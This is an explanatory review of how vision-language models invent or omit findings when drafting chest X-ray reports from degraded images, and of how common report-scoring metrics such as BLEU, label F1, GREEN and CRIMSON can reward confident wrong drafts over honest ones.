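# Hallucinated findings in radiology reports generated from degraded images

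## Radiology reports written by models, and what makes a scan degraded

A radiology report is a written account of what the radiologist saw in a scan and what it probably means for the patient. Vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text, can now draft these reports directly from scans, a task called report generation. The drafts read fluently, but some describe abnormalities that the scan does not show or omit ones that the patient has, and readers often cannot detect either error from the wording. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree on whether the word covers both kinds.

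A degraded image shows less than it should because of noise, blur, poor exposure, poor positioning or missing anatomy, and hospitals produce such images every day. Software that drafts radiology reports is moving towards clinical use. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, described a feature that Aidoc is developing to draft preliminary reports on more than 100 findings. The US Food and Drug Administration gave it a breakthrough designation, which speeds up a device's review but does not approve it. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software that November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

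### The parts of a report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format that most hospital reports roughly follow. The body describes the findings, compares the scan with earlier ones and answers the referring doctor's question. Where appropriate, it also lists anything that may have made the examination less reliable. Unless the report is brief, an impression follows, which is a short conclusion that includes a specific diagnosis when possible.

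A finding is a statement that something is present in the scan or absent from it. Ordinary reports include many absences, because "no pneumothorax" (no air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) tells the doctor that somebody looked. Remarks on technical quality can warn the reader that the image neither confirms an abnormality nor rules it out. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) includes a report on a patient with a nearly opaque right lung. An earlier film had shown air and fluid around that lung, and the radiologist wrote that this was "not as well evaluated on this not fully upright film".

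### How a model writes one

Early systems paired an image-recognition network with a separate text generator (Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues, *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, 2025). Current ones attach an image encoder to a large language model. In the small system described in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025), the encoder takes a frontal chest film of 512 × 512 pixels, divides it into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each square into a list of 384 numbers. A linear projection converts each of these 1,024 lists, or "visual tokens", into a list of 768 numbers, the size that GPT-2, the system's language model, uses for a piece of text. GPT-2 then processes the image and text tokens as a single sequence.

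The text comes out one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, write the probability of a whole report *r* as a product over its tokens:

$$P(r \mid v, u) = \prod_{t=1}^{|r|} P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t})$$

Here *v* stands for the visual tokens, *u* for the written prompt and *r*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> for the tokens the model has produced before token *t*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, often the most probable, and adds it to the input for the next step.

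This procedure runs the same way whether or not the image is readable. The encoder produces 1,024 visual tokens from a sharp film, a blurred one or a black rectangle, and the language model can always compute a most probable next word. It writes a remark such as "limited study" only if those words are the likely continuation.

The text can also reduce the image's influence on the report. Srivastava's group ran LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, on 100 chest X-rays and tracked its attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. As the report grew longer, the weight on the image tokens fell and the weight on the text rose. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what an output depends on, but the trend was pronounced.

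Some models receive more than one image. UniRG-CXR, the model in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), writes the findings and impression from a frontal film, the reason for the examination, and the patient's previous film and report. This design is sensible because radiologists work from the same material, but a correct sentence in the draft may be based more on the previous report than on the current film.

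### Fabrication and omission

The review *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026) uses "hallucination" for findings absent from the image and lists omitted abnormalities as a separate problem. Other authors use the word for both, so a narrower term for each is safer.

A fabrication is a finding reported as present that the scan does not show. Suppose a breathless patient's chest X-ray shows clear lungs, but the draft report reads "small right pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the right lung. The patient may get another scan, or a needle in the chest to drain fluid that is not there, and doctors may take longer to find the real cause of the breathlessness.

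An omission is a real abnormality that the report leaves out or denies. *Call to Action* (Jin, Gilotra and colleagues, 2022) shows two bedside films of one patient from the same day. The badly positioned one cuts off part of the lower left chest, hiding a large effusion that is visible on the other. A draft report on that film that read "no pleural effusion" would be an omission, and a worse one than not mentioning effusion at all, since the doctor would take the question as settled. Missing a pneumothorax is even more dangerous, because an unrecognised one can progress to a life-threatening tension pneumothorax, as *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* notes, and patients on ventilators can deteriorate quickly.

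### How a chest radiograph goes wrong

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* describes a good film. The technologist makes the exposure at the top of a deep breath. The lungs appear mid-grey, and the lower spine and the vessels behind the heart are visible through it. The image includes the tops of the lungs and the costophrenic angles, the corners at the bottom of each lung where fluid tends to collect.

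Films fall short of this in several ways. When too little of the beam gets through the body, a digital detector records more noise. Applied Radiology's *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* reports that this problem occurs mainly in the lower chest, where the soft tissue of the abdomen absorbs the beam. Overexposure is harder to notice because the detector works across a wide range of doses. Movement blurs fine detail, so the College advises keeping exposure times short. A shallow breath makes the lung bases hard to assess. An image that cuts off the tops of the lungs can miss a pneumothorax, and one that cuts off the corners can miss an effusion. Wires, arms and chins cover anatomy. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, 2023) warns that artefacts can also mimic lesions, and that poor films lead human readers into false positives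 as well as false negatives.

Patient rotation makes it harder to define a hallucinated finding. Jin's group show two films of one patient from the same day, and the heart looks grossly enlarged on the rotated film but much less so on the other. If a model writes "enlarged heart" from the rotated film, the finding matches the image but may be wrong about the patient. A study that checks the draft against that film will count the finding as correct, while one that uses the better film may count it as fabricated.

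Image files also lose information after the exposure. Johnson and Pollard's group converted hospital originals into JPEG files with 256 grey levels, using lossy compression, and evened out the contrast. The compression was light, and shrinking a film to 512 × 512 pixels, as UniRG-CXR's developers do to save computation, could well discard more detail. A model also gets one fixed version of the image, whereas a radiologist at a workstation can adjust the grey scale while looking.

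### How common poor films are, and why the sickest patients get them

Published rates of suboptimal images range from almost none to almost all, and much of the variation comes from what the auditors counted as suboptimal. Dasegowda and colleagues cite audits that judged 83% to 96% of chest films suboptimal. But the most common fault in the Okeji audit of 800 films was a beam wider than necessary, which affects radiation dose far more than it affects reading the film. The highest rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a finding is hard to see.

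In a study by Jin's group, radiology residents at a New York hospital graded 500 bedside films and called 231 (46.2%) problematic. About half of the problematic films had anatomy cut off or hidden, about half had objects lying over the chest, and 13.4% showed severe rotation. For 168 of the problematic films, the patient had another film within a week, and the residents judged that the technical fault had affected the detection of disease in 73 of those cases (43.5%). The 43.5% figure may be somewhat too high because new disease can appear within a week.

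How often chest films have technical faults depends heavily on the patients. *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* covers 100 films of COVID-19 patients from spring 2020, nearly all taken with the patient sitting or lying down. Only four were satisfactory in every respect; 80 were rotated, 52 were over- or under-penetrated, and in 41 a shallow breath obscured the lower lungs. Tuberculosis screening involves younger people who are mostly well enough to cooperate, but *Technical Quality and Diagnostic Impact of Chest X-rays in Tuberculosis Screening* still found a technical issue in 57% of 250 films, ranging from 32% at one site to 92% at another. Overexposure was the most common issue, at 26%, while motion affected 2%. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, rated 499 consecutive films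 from four hospitals and found none poor and only six "appropriate", with the rest rated higher. All 499 were posterior-anterior films, in which the beam enters from the back and the patient normally has to stand.

Patients in intensive care usually cannot stand. The technologist brings a portable machine to the bed and takes the film from the front, often from 40 inches instead of the ideal 72, which magnifies the heart, as *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* explains. Patients may be in pain or unable to take a deep breath on request. Tubes and monitor leads cross the chest, and Jin's focus group of technologist managers reported that staff were often unsure how to move them or not certified to do so. When patients lie flat, some findings will be missed even with a flawless exposure and a perfect reader, because fluid around the lung becomes hard to tell from disease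 within it and free air does not gather in its usual place at the top and side. *Lung ultrasound and supine chest X-ray use in modern adult intensive care* estimates that about 30% of pneumothoraces are not visible on bedside films and that readers can miss 10% to 25% of effusions. Across studies of films taken lying down, the share of pneumothoraces detected ranges from 9% to 75%.

### What a radiologist does with a poor film

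The technologist often deals with a degraded film first, by rejecting it and taking another. In most studies that Dasegowda and colleagues reviewed, the reject rate for chest films was between 4% and 15%, well below the share that auditors call suboptimal. In one large count, staff rejected only 3% of portable chest films, but that hardly shows that bedside films are good. Dasegowda's group suggest that staff keep many poor films because the fault is minor or because a second attempt would have the same fault. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a study at NYU Langone Medical Center of 87 chest examinations that technologists had repeated for quality. Most of the repeats did not change the diagnosis, so a poor film can still be good enough to diagnose from.

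When only a poor film is available, the radiologist can call the study limited, name the part of the chest that the film does not show, or recommend a different test. The radiologist can also hedge. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes hedging, which evades commitment, from a proper statement of uncertainty, which tells the doctor what is in doubt. *Radiology reporting* lists the usual hedging phrases, including "no definite", "no gross" and "suspicious for". Radiologists also use these phrases out of habit on good films, so a hedge in a generated draft is weak evidence that poor image quality affected the text.

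### MIMIC-CXR and the 14 CheXpert labels

Most studies of report generation train or test their models on MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) introduced in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. It contains 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients who passed through the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. Each examination includes the radiologist's original report, which researchers use as the reference for scoring a generated one. A third of the images are portable films. The team did not filter for quality, so the set includes badly positioned patients, missing anatomy and obstructing objects as often as they occurred in the hospital's images.

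The reference reports also contain errors. Niehoff's group compared routine reports from their hospitals with a consensus reading that used other X-rays and CT scans where these existed. The routine reports included 88% of effusions but only 52% of lung nodules and masses. So a nodule that appears in a model's report but not in the reference report is sometimes real.

Researchers compare the content of reports by reducing them to labels. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced 14 labels, chosen for their clinical importance and how often they appear in reports. It also introduced a rule-based program that marks each label as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. Johnson and Pollard's group applied that program and a second one to MIMIC-CXR. The counts below come from the 222,750 examinations in its training portion.

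| Label | Meaning | Present | Denied | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | partial collapse of a lung | 45,088 | 937 | 9,897 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | 39,094 | 15,860 | 5,924 |
| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid or other material | 10,487 | 7,939 | 3,022 |
| Edema | excess fluid in the lung tissue | 26,455 | 25,246 | 11,781 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | widened outline of the heart and central chest | 7,004 | 5,271 | 9,307 |
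| Fracture | broken bone | 3,768 | 880 | 299 |
| Lung lesion | nodule or mass | 6,129 | 842 | 1,020 |
| Lung opacity | area whiter than normal lung | 50,916 | 2,868 | 2,110 |
| Pleural effusion | fluid around a lung | 53,188 | 27,072 | 5,345 |
| Pleural other | other abnormality of the lung lining | 1,961 | 120 | 728 |
| Pneumonia | lung infection | 15,769 | 24,205 | 17,789 |
| Pneumothorax | air around a lung | 9,317 | 42,335 | 868 |
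| Support devices | tubes, lines, pacemakers | 65,637 | 3,070 | 96 |
| No finding | none of the abnormalities present | 75,163 | – | – |

Radiologists noted the absence of a pneumothorax more than four times as often as they reported one, but they almost never noted the absence of atelectasis. A model trained on these reports learns these reporting habits as well as the medical content.

None of the 14 labels records image quality, and the programs are bad at recognising the uncertainty that a careful radiologist adds when the film is poor. Johnson and Pollard's group tested them on 687 reports that a radiologist had labelled by hand. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of true items that are flagged. For pneumonia, the CheXpert program scored 0.96 at spotting a mention, 0.78 at recognising a denial and 0.47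 at recognising uncertainty.

A model given a degraded image could fabricate more findings, omit more, or both. It could also default to the wording used for a normal scan, which would reduce fabrications but leave real disease unreported. Studies therefore need to track the two errors separately as image quality falls.

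## How a poorer image could lead to invented or missing findings

Researchers often explain hallucination in report generation as the model relying on patterns in its training text when the image provides too little information. For degraded scans, this explanation is still a theory, but it yields numerical predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

### Falling back on prevalence

Developers train a report model on scans paired with their reports, adjusting it until the radiologist's words become more probable. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, minimise the usual loss for this. In the notation of the previous section it is:

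$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log P(r_t \mid v, u, r_{<t})$$

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word that the radiologist actually wrote.

Now take a group of scans that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share *π* of their reports state a certain finding. If the model assigns that statement the probability *q* on every scan in the group, its average loss on the statement is:

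$$-\pi \log q - (1-\pi)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when *q* equals *π*, so training pushes the model's probability for a finding towards that finding's frequency within a group of scans that look alike to the model. When films are sharp, the groups are narrow. Films with an obvious effusion fall into one group and films with clear lungs into another, so *π* is close to 1 or 0. Blur merges the groups, and in the extreme case all scans look the same and *π* is the finding's prevalence in the training set.

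Bayes' rule describes the same slide for a single film, with *F* for the finding and *π* now for its prevalence:

$$\frac{P(F \mid v)}{P(\text{not } F \mid v)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(v \mid F)}{P(v \mid \text{not } F)}$$

The last fraction measures how much better the image fits a patient with the finding than one without it. As the image loses detail, this fraction approaches 1, and the result depends only on the prevalence.

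The argument assumes that the training set contained films about as poor as the one in question. MIMIC-CXR has many ordinary bad films, but training does not determine how a model responds to an image unlike any in its training set. Some models tend to report disease when they receive no image, which prevalence alone would not predict.

The best-known demonstration used ordinary photographs and older models. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to pictures in small steps. One picture showed a black banana among other fruit. As the noise grew, the probability of the word "black" fell, and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text. On a larger set of noisy pictures, the models were more likely to hallucinate objects that were common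 in the training images or that often appear alongside something actually in the picture.

Report models may also miss disease because they learn to ignore the image. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) argues that a language model can produce sentences about normal anatomy from its text training alone but needs the image for sentences about disease, so training on normal sentences reinforces the habit of ignoring the image. The F1 score of the paper's model rose from 0.304 to 0.427 when it was trained only on positive findings. That fits the argument, although some of the gain may come from the change in the target text.

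### A worked example

Suppose 29% of scans show a certain finding and the image carries no information about it. Johnson and colleagues found support devices at about this rate, in 28.8% of the MIMIC-CXR training examinations. A well-trained model would give the finding a probability of 0.29. Draft reports rarely print probabilities, so the software has to turn 0.29 into a statement that the finding is present or absent.

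If the software always writes the more likely statement, it writes "absent" every time, so it never fabricates the finding but omits it in 29% of scans. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it writes "present" in 29% of reports regardless of the patient. Fabrications and omissions then each occur in about 20.6% of scans (0.29 × 0.71). Sampling makes more errors in total (41.2% against 29%), but it reports some of the real cases.

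Both kinds of software exist. Yang's group used beam search, which looks for the most probable text and produces the same text every time. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, sampled from the more probable tokens and discarded the unlikely ones, so their model, RadTex, falls somewhere between the two rules.

The errors change once the prevalence passes one half. *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023) lists support devices in 28.5% of the MIMIC-CXR images it used but in 57.6% of those from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. A model trained on the Stanford films and tested on similar patients would do the following with an uninformative image:

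| Prevalence | How the software chooses | Fabrications, % of scans | Omissions, % of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | always the likelier statement | 0 | 29 |
| 29% | sampling in proportion | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 57.6% | always the likelier statement | 42.4 | 0 |
| 57.6% | sampling in proportion | 24.4 | 24.4 |

So given the same unreadable film, one model could report a pacemaker and another could report none, whether or not the patient has one. The difference could arise solely because their training films came from different places.

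Real reports can also leave a finding out, so it matters how often radiologists write each statement. *ORGAN* (2023) counts 190,356 denials of pneumothorax in the MIMIC-CXR training reports against 8,707 positive mentions. Denials appear in roughly 70% of those reports, so "no pneumothorax" is the most likely statement about a film that shows nothing. (Johnson's group counted far fewer denials, probably because they mostly labelled the short impressions.) Lung opacity has the opposite pattern, so a draft that mentions it is likely to go on to report it as present.

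### Artefacts that resemble disease

A poor image can also mislead the model instead of leaving it to fall back on prevalence. A skin fold may look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and a shallow breath crowds the vessels at the lung bases so that they resemble mild oedema. In Bayes' rule, the image fraction then moves away from 1 in the wrong direction. The model could therefore invent a rare finding with high confidence, based on the image rather than on prevalence.

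A model can also mistake real disease for a technical fault. Yang's group show two films on which a fine-tuned model without their added modules reported "low lung volumes" with vascular crowding, which a shallow breath produces. In one case, the radiologist had reported an enlarged heart, prominent vessels and a small left effusion, but the draft ruled out the effusion. In the other, the radiologist had reported mild pulmonary oedema and no effusion, but the draft left out the oedema and suggested a possible small effusion. The group chose these cases to demonstrate their method, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen.

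Evidence from noisy photographs does not settle which mechanism dominates. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) separates hallucinated objects that persist when noise is added from those that appear only afterwards. After 100 steps of noise, the great majority were new, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models were misreading the image. But an object could also be new because noise weakened the evidence against it and the model fell back on how common that object usually is.

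### Missing anatomy described as clear

Cropping removes part of the scan and leaves the rest sharp. Suppose a film cuts off the left costophrenic angle, where a small effusion would collect. The visual tokens contain nothing from that corner, but the rest of the film looks healthy, and radiologists usually write that there is no effusion when a film looks healthy. The model is therefore most likely to write the same. Resizing may add to the problem, because a cropped film then fills the model's fixed frame just as a complete one does. To avoid the error, the model would have to detect that a region is missing and report it, and it would need enough training reports in which radiologists did this.

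Some of those reports set the opposite example. In the MIMIC-CXR report on the nearly opaque right lung, the radiologist described the heart's contours as "somewhat obscured but unremarkable". The labelling software recorded this as no cardiomegaly and dropped the qualification. A model trained on such text can learn to describe obscured structures as normal, and a score based on the labels would not penalise this.

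### The bedside film as a sign of illness

A chest X-ray too poor to show the lungs properly may still show signs that the patient was in intensive care, such as wires across the chest, a beam that entered from the front, and the scanner's own grain and contrast. These features predict disease but are not part of it. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found that when a report mentioned support devices, the odds of a "no finding" image were 0.03 times what they were otherwise. The paper's explanation is that patients with devices are usually in intensive care and ill in other ways.

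Image models pick up information about how a scan was made. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on internal image features extracted from 18 public models. The classifiers were 85.7% accurate at identifying the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one.

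This means a model given a poor bedside film can fall back on how common a finding is among bedside films, rather than across the whole training set. Suppose, purely for illustration, that effusion appears in 23% of all films but in 60% of bedside ones. Software that always writes the more likely statement would omit effusions on a featureless image and invent them on a poor image that still looked like a bedside film. Reporting an effusion may even be the better guess for the average patient in intensive care, but it is still a finding that the scan does not show.

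A report's wording can also vary with where the scan was taken. In *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (2026), a study of dental CT reports, the scanning centre predicted which stock sentences a report contained better than a model's reading of the image did. The areas under the curve were 0.718 for the centre and 0.663 for the image reading, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same holds for chest reports, a model that recognised the hospital could produce much of a plausible report without using any anatomy.

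### Statements that no single image could support

Some sentences in training reports have no basis in the accompanying scan, however good it is. The most common kind compares the scan with an earlier one. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) found a keyword associated with earlier scans in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports, though one of those words, "change", has other uses. These comparisons are a useful check on the theory because even a perfect image doesn't show whether an earlier one exists. If the theory is right, a model given only that image should follow the patterns in its training reports.

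In 2023, Quigley's group found that 43.0% of RadTex's reports referred to earlier scans that the model had never received. When they removed sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the references fell by 99.8% and the clinical score fell by 4.0%. Their filter searched for "prior" and "compar", so it would have missed "unchanged" and "stable", and the true rate may have been higher than 43.0%. Longer keyword lists can overcount. The list of 43 word fragments in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) flagged 0.76 references per generated report, while radiologists counted 0.63.

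Later work also counted other things that one film cannot show, such as past procedures, other views and phone calls to the referring doctor. In *LLM-RG4*, Wang, Sun and colleagues found such content in 55% to 92% of the reports from six open models, and in 1.5% of those from their own model, trained on rewritten reports. The problem persisted in 2026, when Li, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce it without retraining in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*.

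These errors can also occur with clear images, but a poor image could make them more harmful. A phrase like "unchanged small effusion" contains a finding as well as a comparison, and an unclear image provides less evidence to contradict that finding.

### Text copied from other patients' reports

Some systems search a database for similar scans and add the reports on those scans to the model's prompt, which gives the model a source of text besides its training. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 MIMIC-CXR examinations from 27 patients. The database held 400 examinations of other patients. BiomedCLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers, selected the three closest matches, and LLaVA-1.5, a general model with no radiology training, wrote the report.

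The group tested each scan under three conditions: the image alone, the image with the three retrieved reports, and the image with three reports chosen to describe different disease. They counted a finding as a retrieval-induced hallucination if it appeared in the draft and in a retrieved report but not in the reference report, so the definition covers only fabricated findings.

| | Image alone | Retrieved reports | Mismatched reports |
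|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Omission rate | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |

The retrieved reports doubled the clinical score but also more than doubled the share of drafts with an unsupported finding. This would have looked like an improvement if only the F1 score had been reported.

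Three full reports mention many findings, so a draft might match one of them by chance. To measure this, Idoko's group compared the image-only drafts with the reports that had been withheld from the model. The overlap was 18%, far below the 76% when the model received the reports. Copied text is stronger evidence that the model drew on them. With retrieved reports in the prompt, 95% of drafts contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference. None of the image-only drafts did. The longest such run in a draft was typically 17 words. Some of the copied passages described another patient's catheter, goitre or missing breast.

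The group's explanation is that image similarity reflects anatomy and technique more than disease. As evidence, they report that 24 of the 28 normal scans retrieved at least one abnormal report. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 72 of the 100 test scans were abnormal. If the database had the same mix, three reports picked at random would include an abnormal one about 98% of the time, so the search did only slightly better than chance. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues offer firmer support. They asked a radiologist which of two films was clinically closer to a third, and BiomedCLIP's similarity scores agreed with the radiologist's choice in 46% of 300 cases, no better than chance.

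Idoko's group did not degrade any images, so the effects of poor scans described here are inferred. A blurred bedside film would probably match other blurred bedside films, whose patients tend to be sicker, giving the model more findings of disease to copy. Systems that receive the patient's own previous report carry a similar risk. If an effusion has drained since the last film and the new film is unclear, the system may well repeat the old sentence about it in the new draft.

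### What the theory predicts

If software mainly falls back on prevalence, it should miss rare findings as image quality drops. Pneumothorax, fracture and lung lesions each appear in fewer than 5% of the MIMIC-CXR training examinations. Software that always writes the most likely text should start missing them early in that decline. It should state that there is no pneumothorax, but leave fractures and lung lesions unmentioned.

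Software that samples should also invent findings, mostly common ones. With an uninformative image and the MIMIC-CXR frequencies, it would invent a lung opacity in about 17% of scans and a pneumothorax in about 4%. Nearly all the pneumothoraces it reported would be wrong, because a blind guess is right only as often as the finding occurs. Quigley and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ordinary test films, where RadTex was right more often when it reported findings that were more common in training. This result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because a model also has fewer examples of rare findings to learn from.

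Invented findings should also come in groups. VisualCheXbert's analysis found that a reported effusion raised the odds of a lung opacity by a factor of 4.4, and each invented finding becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. On films that look as if they came from intensive care, the model's probability for common findings could exceed one half, and even software that always picks the more likely statement would start to invent them.

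Experiments that add noise or crop scans can separate some of these mechanisms. If the model invents a finding because it is common, the finding should appear in only some of the draft reports sampled for the same film. If an artefact causes the invention, the finding should recur across drafts and disappear when the technologist retakes the film without the artefact. Cropping should mainly produce false denials of findings in the missing part of the chest and leave the sentences about the rest of the film as accurate as before.

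## What report scores measure and which errors they hide

Experiments on poor images often produce more drafts than radiologists have time to read. Researchers therefore use software that compares each draft with the radiologist's reference report and gives it a single score, usually between 0 and 1. Some of these scores hardly change when a draft reverses the diagnosis. Others drop, but give the same value to drafts with very different mixes of invented and omitted findings.

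### Scores that count shared words

BLEU, a score from machine translation, is still the most common choice. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) counted 90 works that report it and 81 that report ROUGE-L. The simplest version, BLEU-1, is the share of the draft's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the draft is shorter than the reference:

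$$\text{BLEU-1} = \frac{m}{g} \times \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-k/g}\right)$$

*g* is the number of words in the generated report, *k* the number in the reference and *m* the number of matches. A repeated word matches only as often as it occurs in the reference. BLEU-4 also compares runs of two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the series' share of the generated report with its share of the reference.

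Suppose a patient's reference report reads: "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." A model receives a film that cuts off the left lung base and generates: "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." This draft includes a false pneumothorax and rules out the real effusion. But it contains the same ten words as the reference, so its BLEU-1 is a perfect 1.0. Its BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which partly depend on word order, are 0.61 and 0.80, which would still be remarkable results. *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists a best BLEU-4 of 0.142 for MIMIC-CXR findings.

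Now suppose the model writes: "Limited study. Left lung base cannot be assessed." Only one of the eight words, "left", matches the reference. The length penalty multiplies this 1/8 share by 0.78, giving a BLEU-1 of about 0.10. A developer choosing between models by BLEU would keep the one that reversed the findings.

Real drafts show a milder version of the same problem. Jiang's group tried several prompts for getting GPT-4o to write reports on chest films. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's best BLEU-1 was 16% below the best published result, while its best label F1 was 42% below. The group also found that the conditions GPT-4o named hardly varied with the conditions present. When they supplied the correct conditions, the clinical scores rose but the text-overlap scores improved only a little. But BLEU-4 trailed the best published result by more than label F1 did, so a large gap in text overlap can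 reflect house style as well as mistakes.

### Scores that compare findings

Clinical scores first turn both reports into lists of findings. CheXbert, a neural-network successor to the CheXpert program, assigns the same 14 labels. Researchers usually then calculate F1 for the labels marked present:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* counts findings that both reports contain, *FP* those only in the draft and *FN* those only in the reference. If the reference is right, *FP* counts fabrications and *FN* counts omissions. In the reversed draft, the pneumothorax is a fabrication, the effusion is an omission and nothing matches, so F1 is 0. The honest draft also scores 0, because it doesn't mention the effusion. The CheXpert rules assign "no finding" to a report that mentions no abnormality, so the software may classify "limited study" as a normal scan.

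To calculate RadGraph F1, a program extracts the body parts and observations in each report and the relations between them, such as where an observation is located. The original score is the average of two F1 scores, one for these entities and one for the relations. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes a later variant that compares the entities together with their relations. A correct finding in the wrong place can therefore lower the score, whereas CheXbert's fixed list of labels doesn't record location.

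RaTEScore is more tolerant of differences in wording. According to *HARE* (2025), it extracts medical terms, converts them into lists of numbers that account for synonyms and negation, and measures how similar those lists are. It gives more weight to clinically important types of term. BERTScore also compares lists of numbers, but its lists represent ordinary words. RadCliQ combines several older scores in a linear formula fitted to radiologists' error counts, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *RadEval*.

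### Scores graded by a language model

The newest scores ask a language model to compare the reports and list the errors. For *GREEN* (2024), Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues trained a model of about seven billion parameters on GPT-4's judgements of 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. It counts six kinds of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons that the reference does not make and omitted changes since an earlier scan. The score uses only the errors that the judge considers clinically significant:

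$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

If no findings match, GREEN is 0. The judge's instructions are not entirely consistent. In the version from *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026), the judge has to identify false and missing findings but is also instructed, "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports."

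*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) scores only abnormal findings and weights them by urgency. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that changes treatment but can wait, 0.25 for a minor one, and 0 for an expected change, such as a worn spine in an elderly patient. A perfect draft scores 1. If the patient has an abnormality that matters, a draft that calls everything normal scores 0, and false findings can push the score towards −1.

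The table shows five scores for the reversed draft, a false all-clear and the honest draft. The GREEN and CRIMSON values are based on the assumption that the judge counts normal findings as matches for GREEN, treats both reversed findings as significant and rates a pneumothorax as urgent.

| Draft | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Label F1 | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
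| No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Limited study. Left lung base cannot be assessed. | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the five scores ranks the honest draft above the false all-clear, though CRIMSON does rank it above the reversed draft. This matters for training as well as testing, because tuning a model towards BLEU or GREEN rewards definite statements about every film.

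Scores for a blank report show the same incentive. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) compared a blank report with drafts from MAIRA-2, a radiology model, on 150 examinations. With ties counted as half a win, the blank report won in 1% of cases under BLEU-4, 11% under GREEN, 21% under CheXbert F1 and 55% under CRIMSON.

Schwartz's group propose RadRef, a score that needs no reference report. An image model estimates the probability *I* of each of 69 findings from the film. Before weighting, a draft scores *I* − 0.75 for asserting a finding, 0.25 − *I* for denying it, and 0 for leaving it out. If the image model gives the effusion a probability of 0.80, the false all-clear loses 0.55 for denying it and the honest draft loses nothing.

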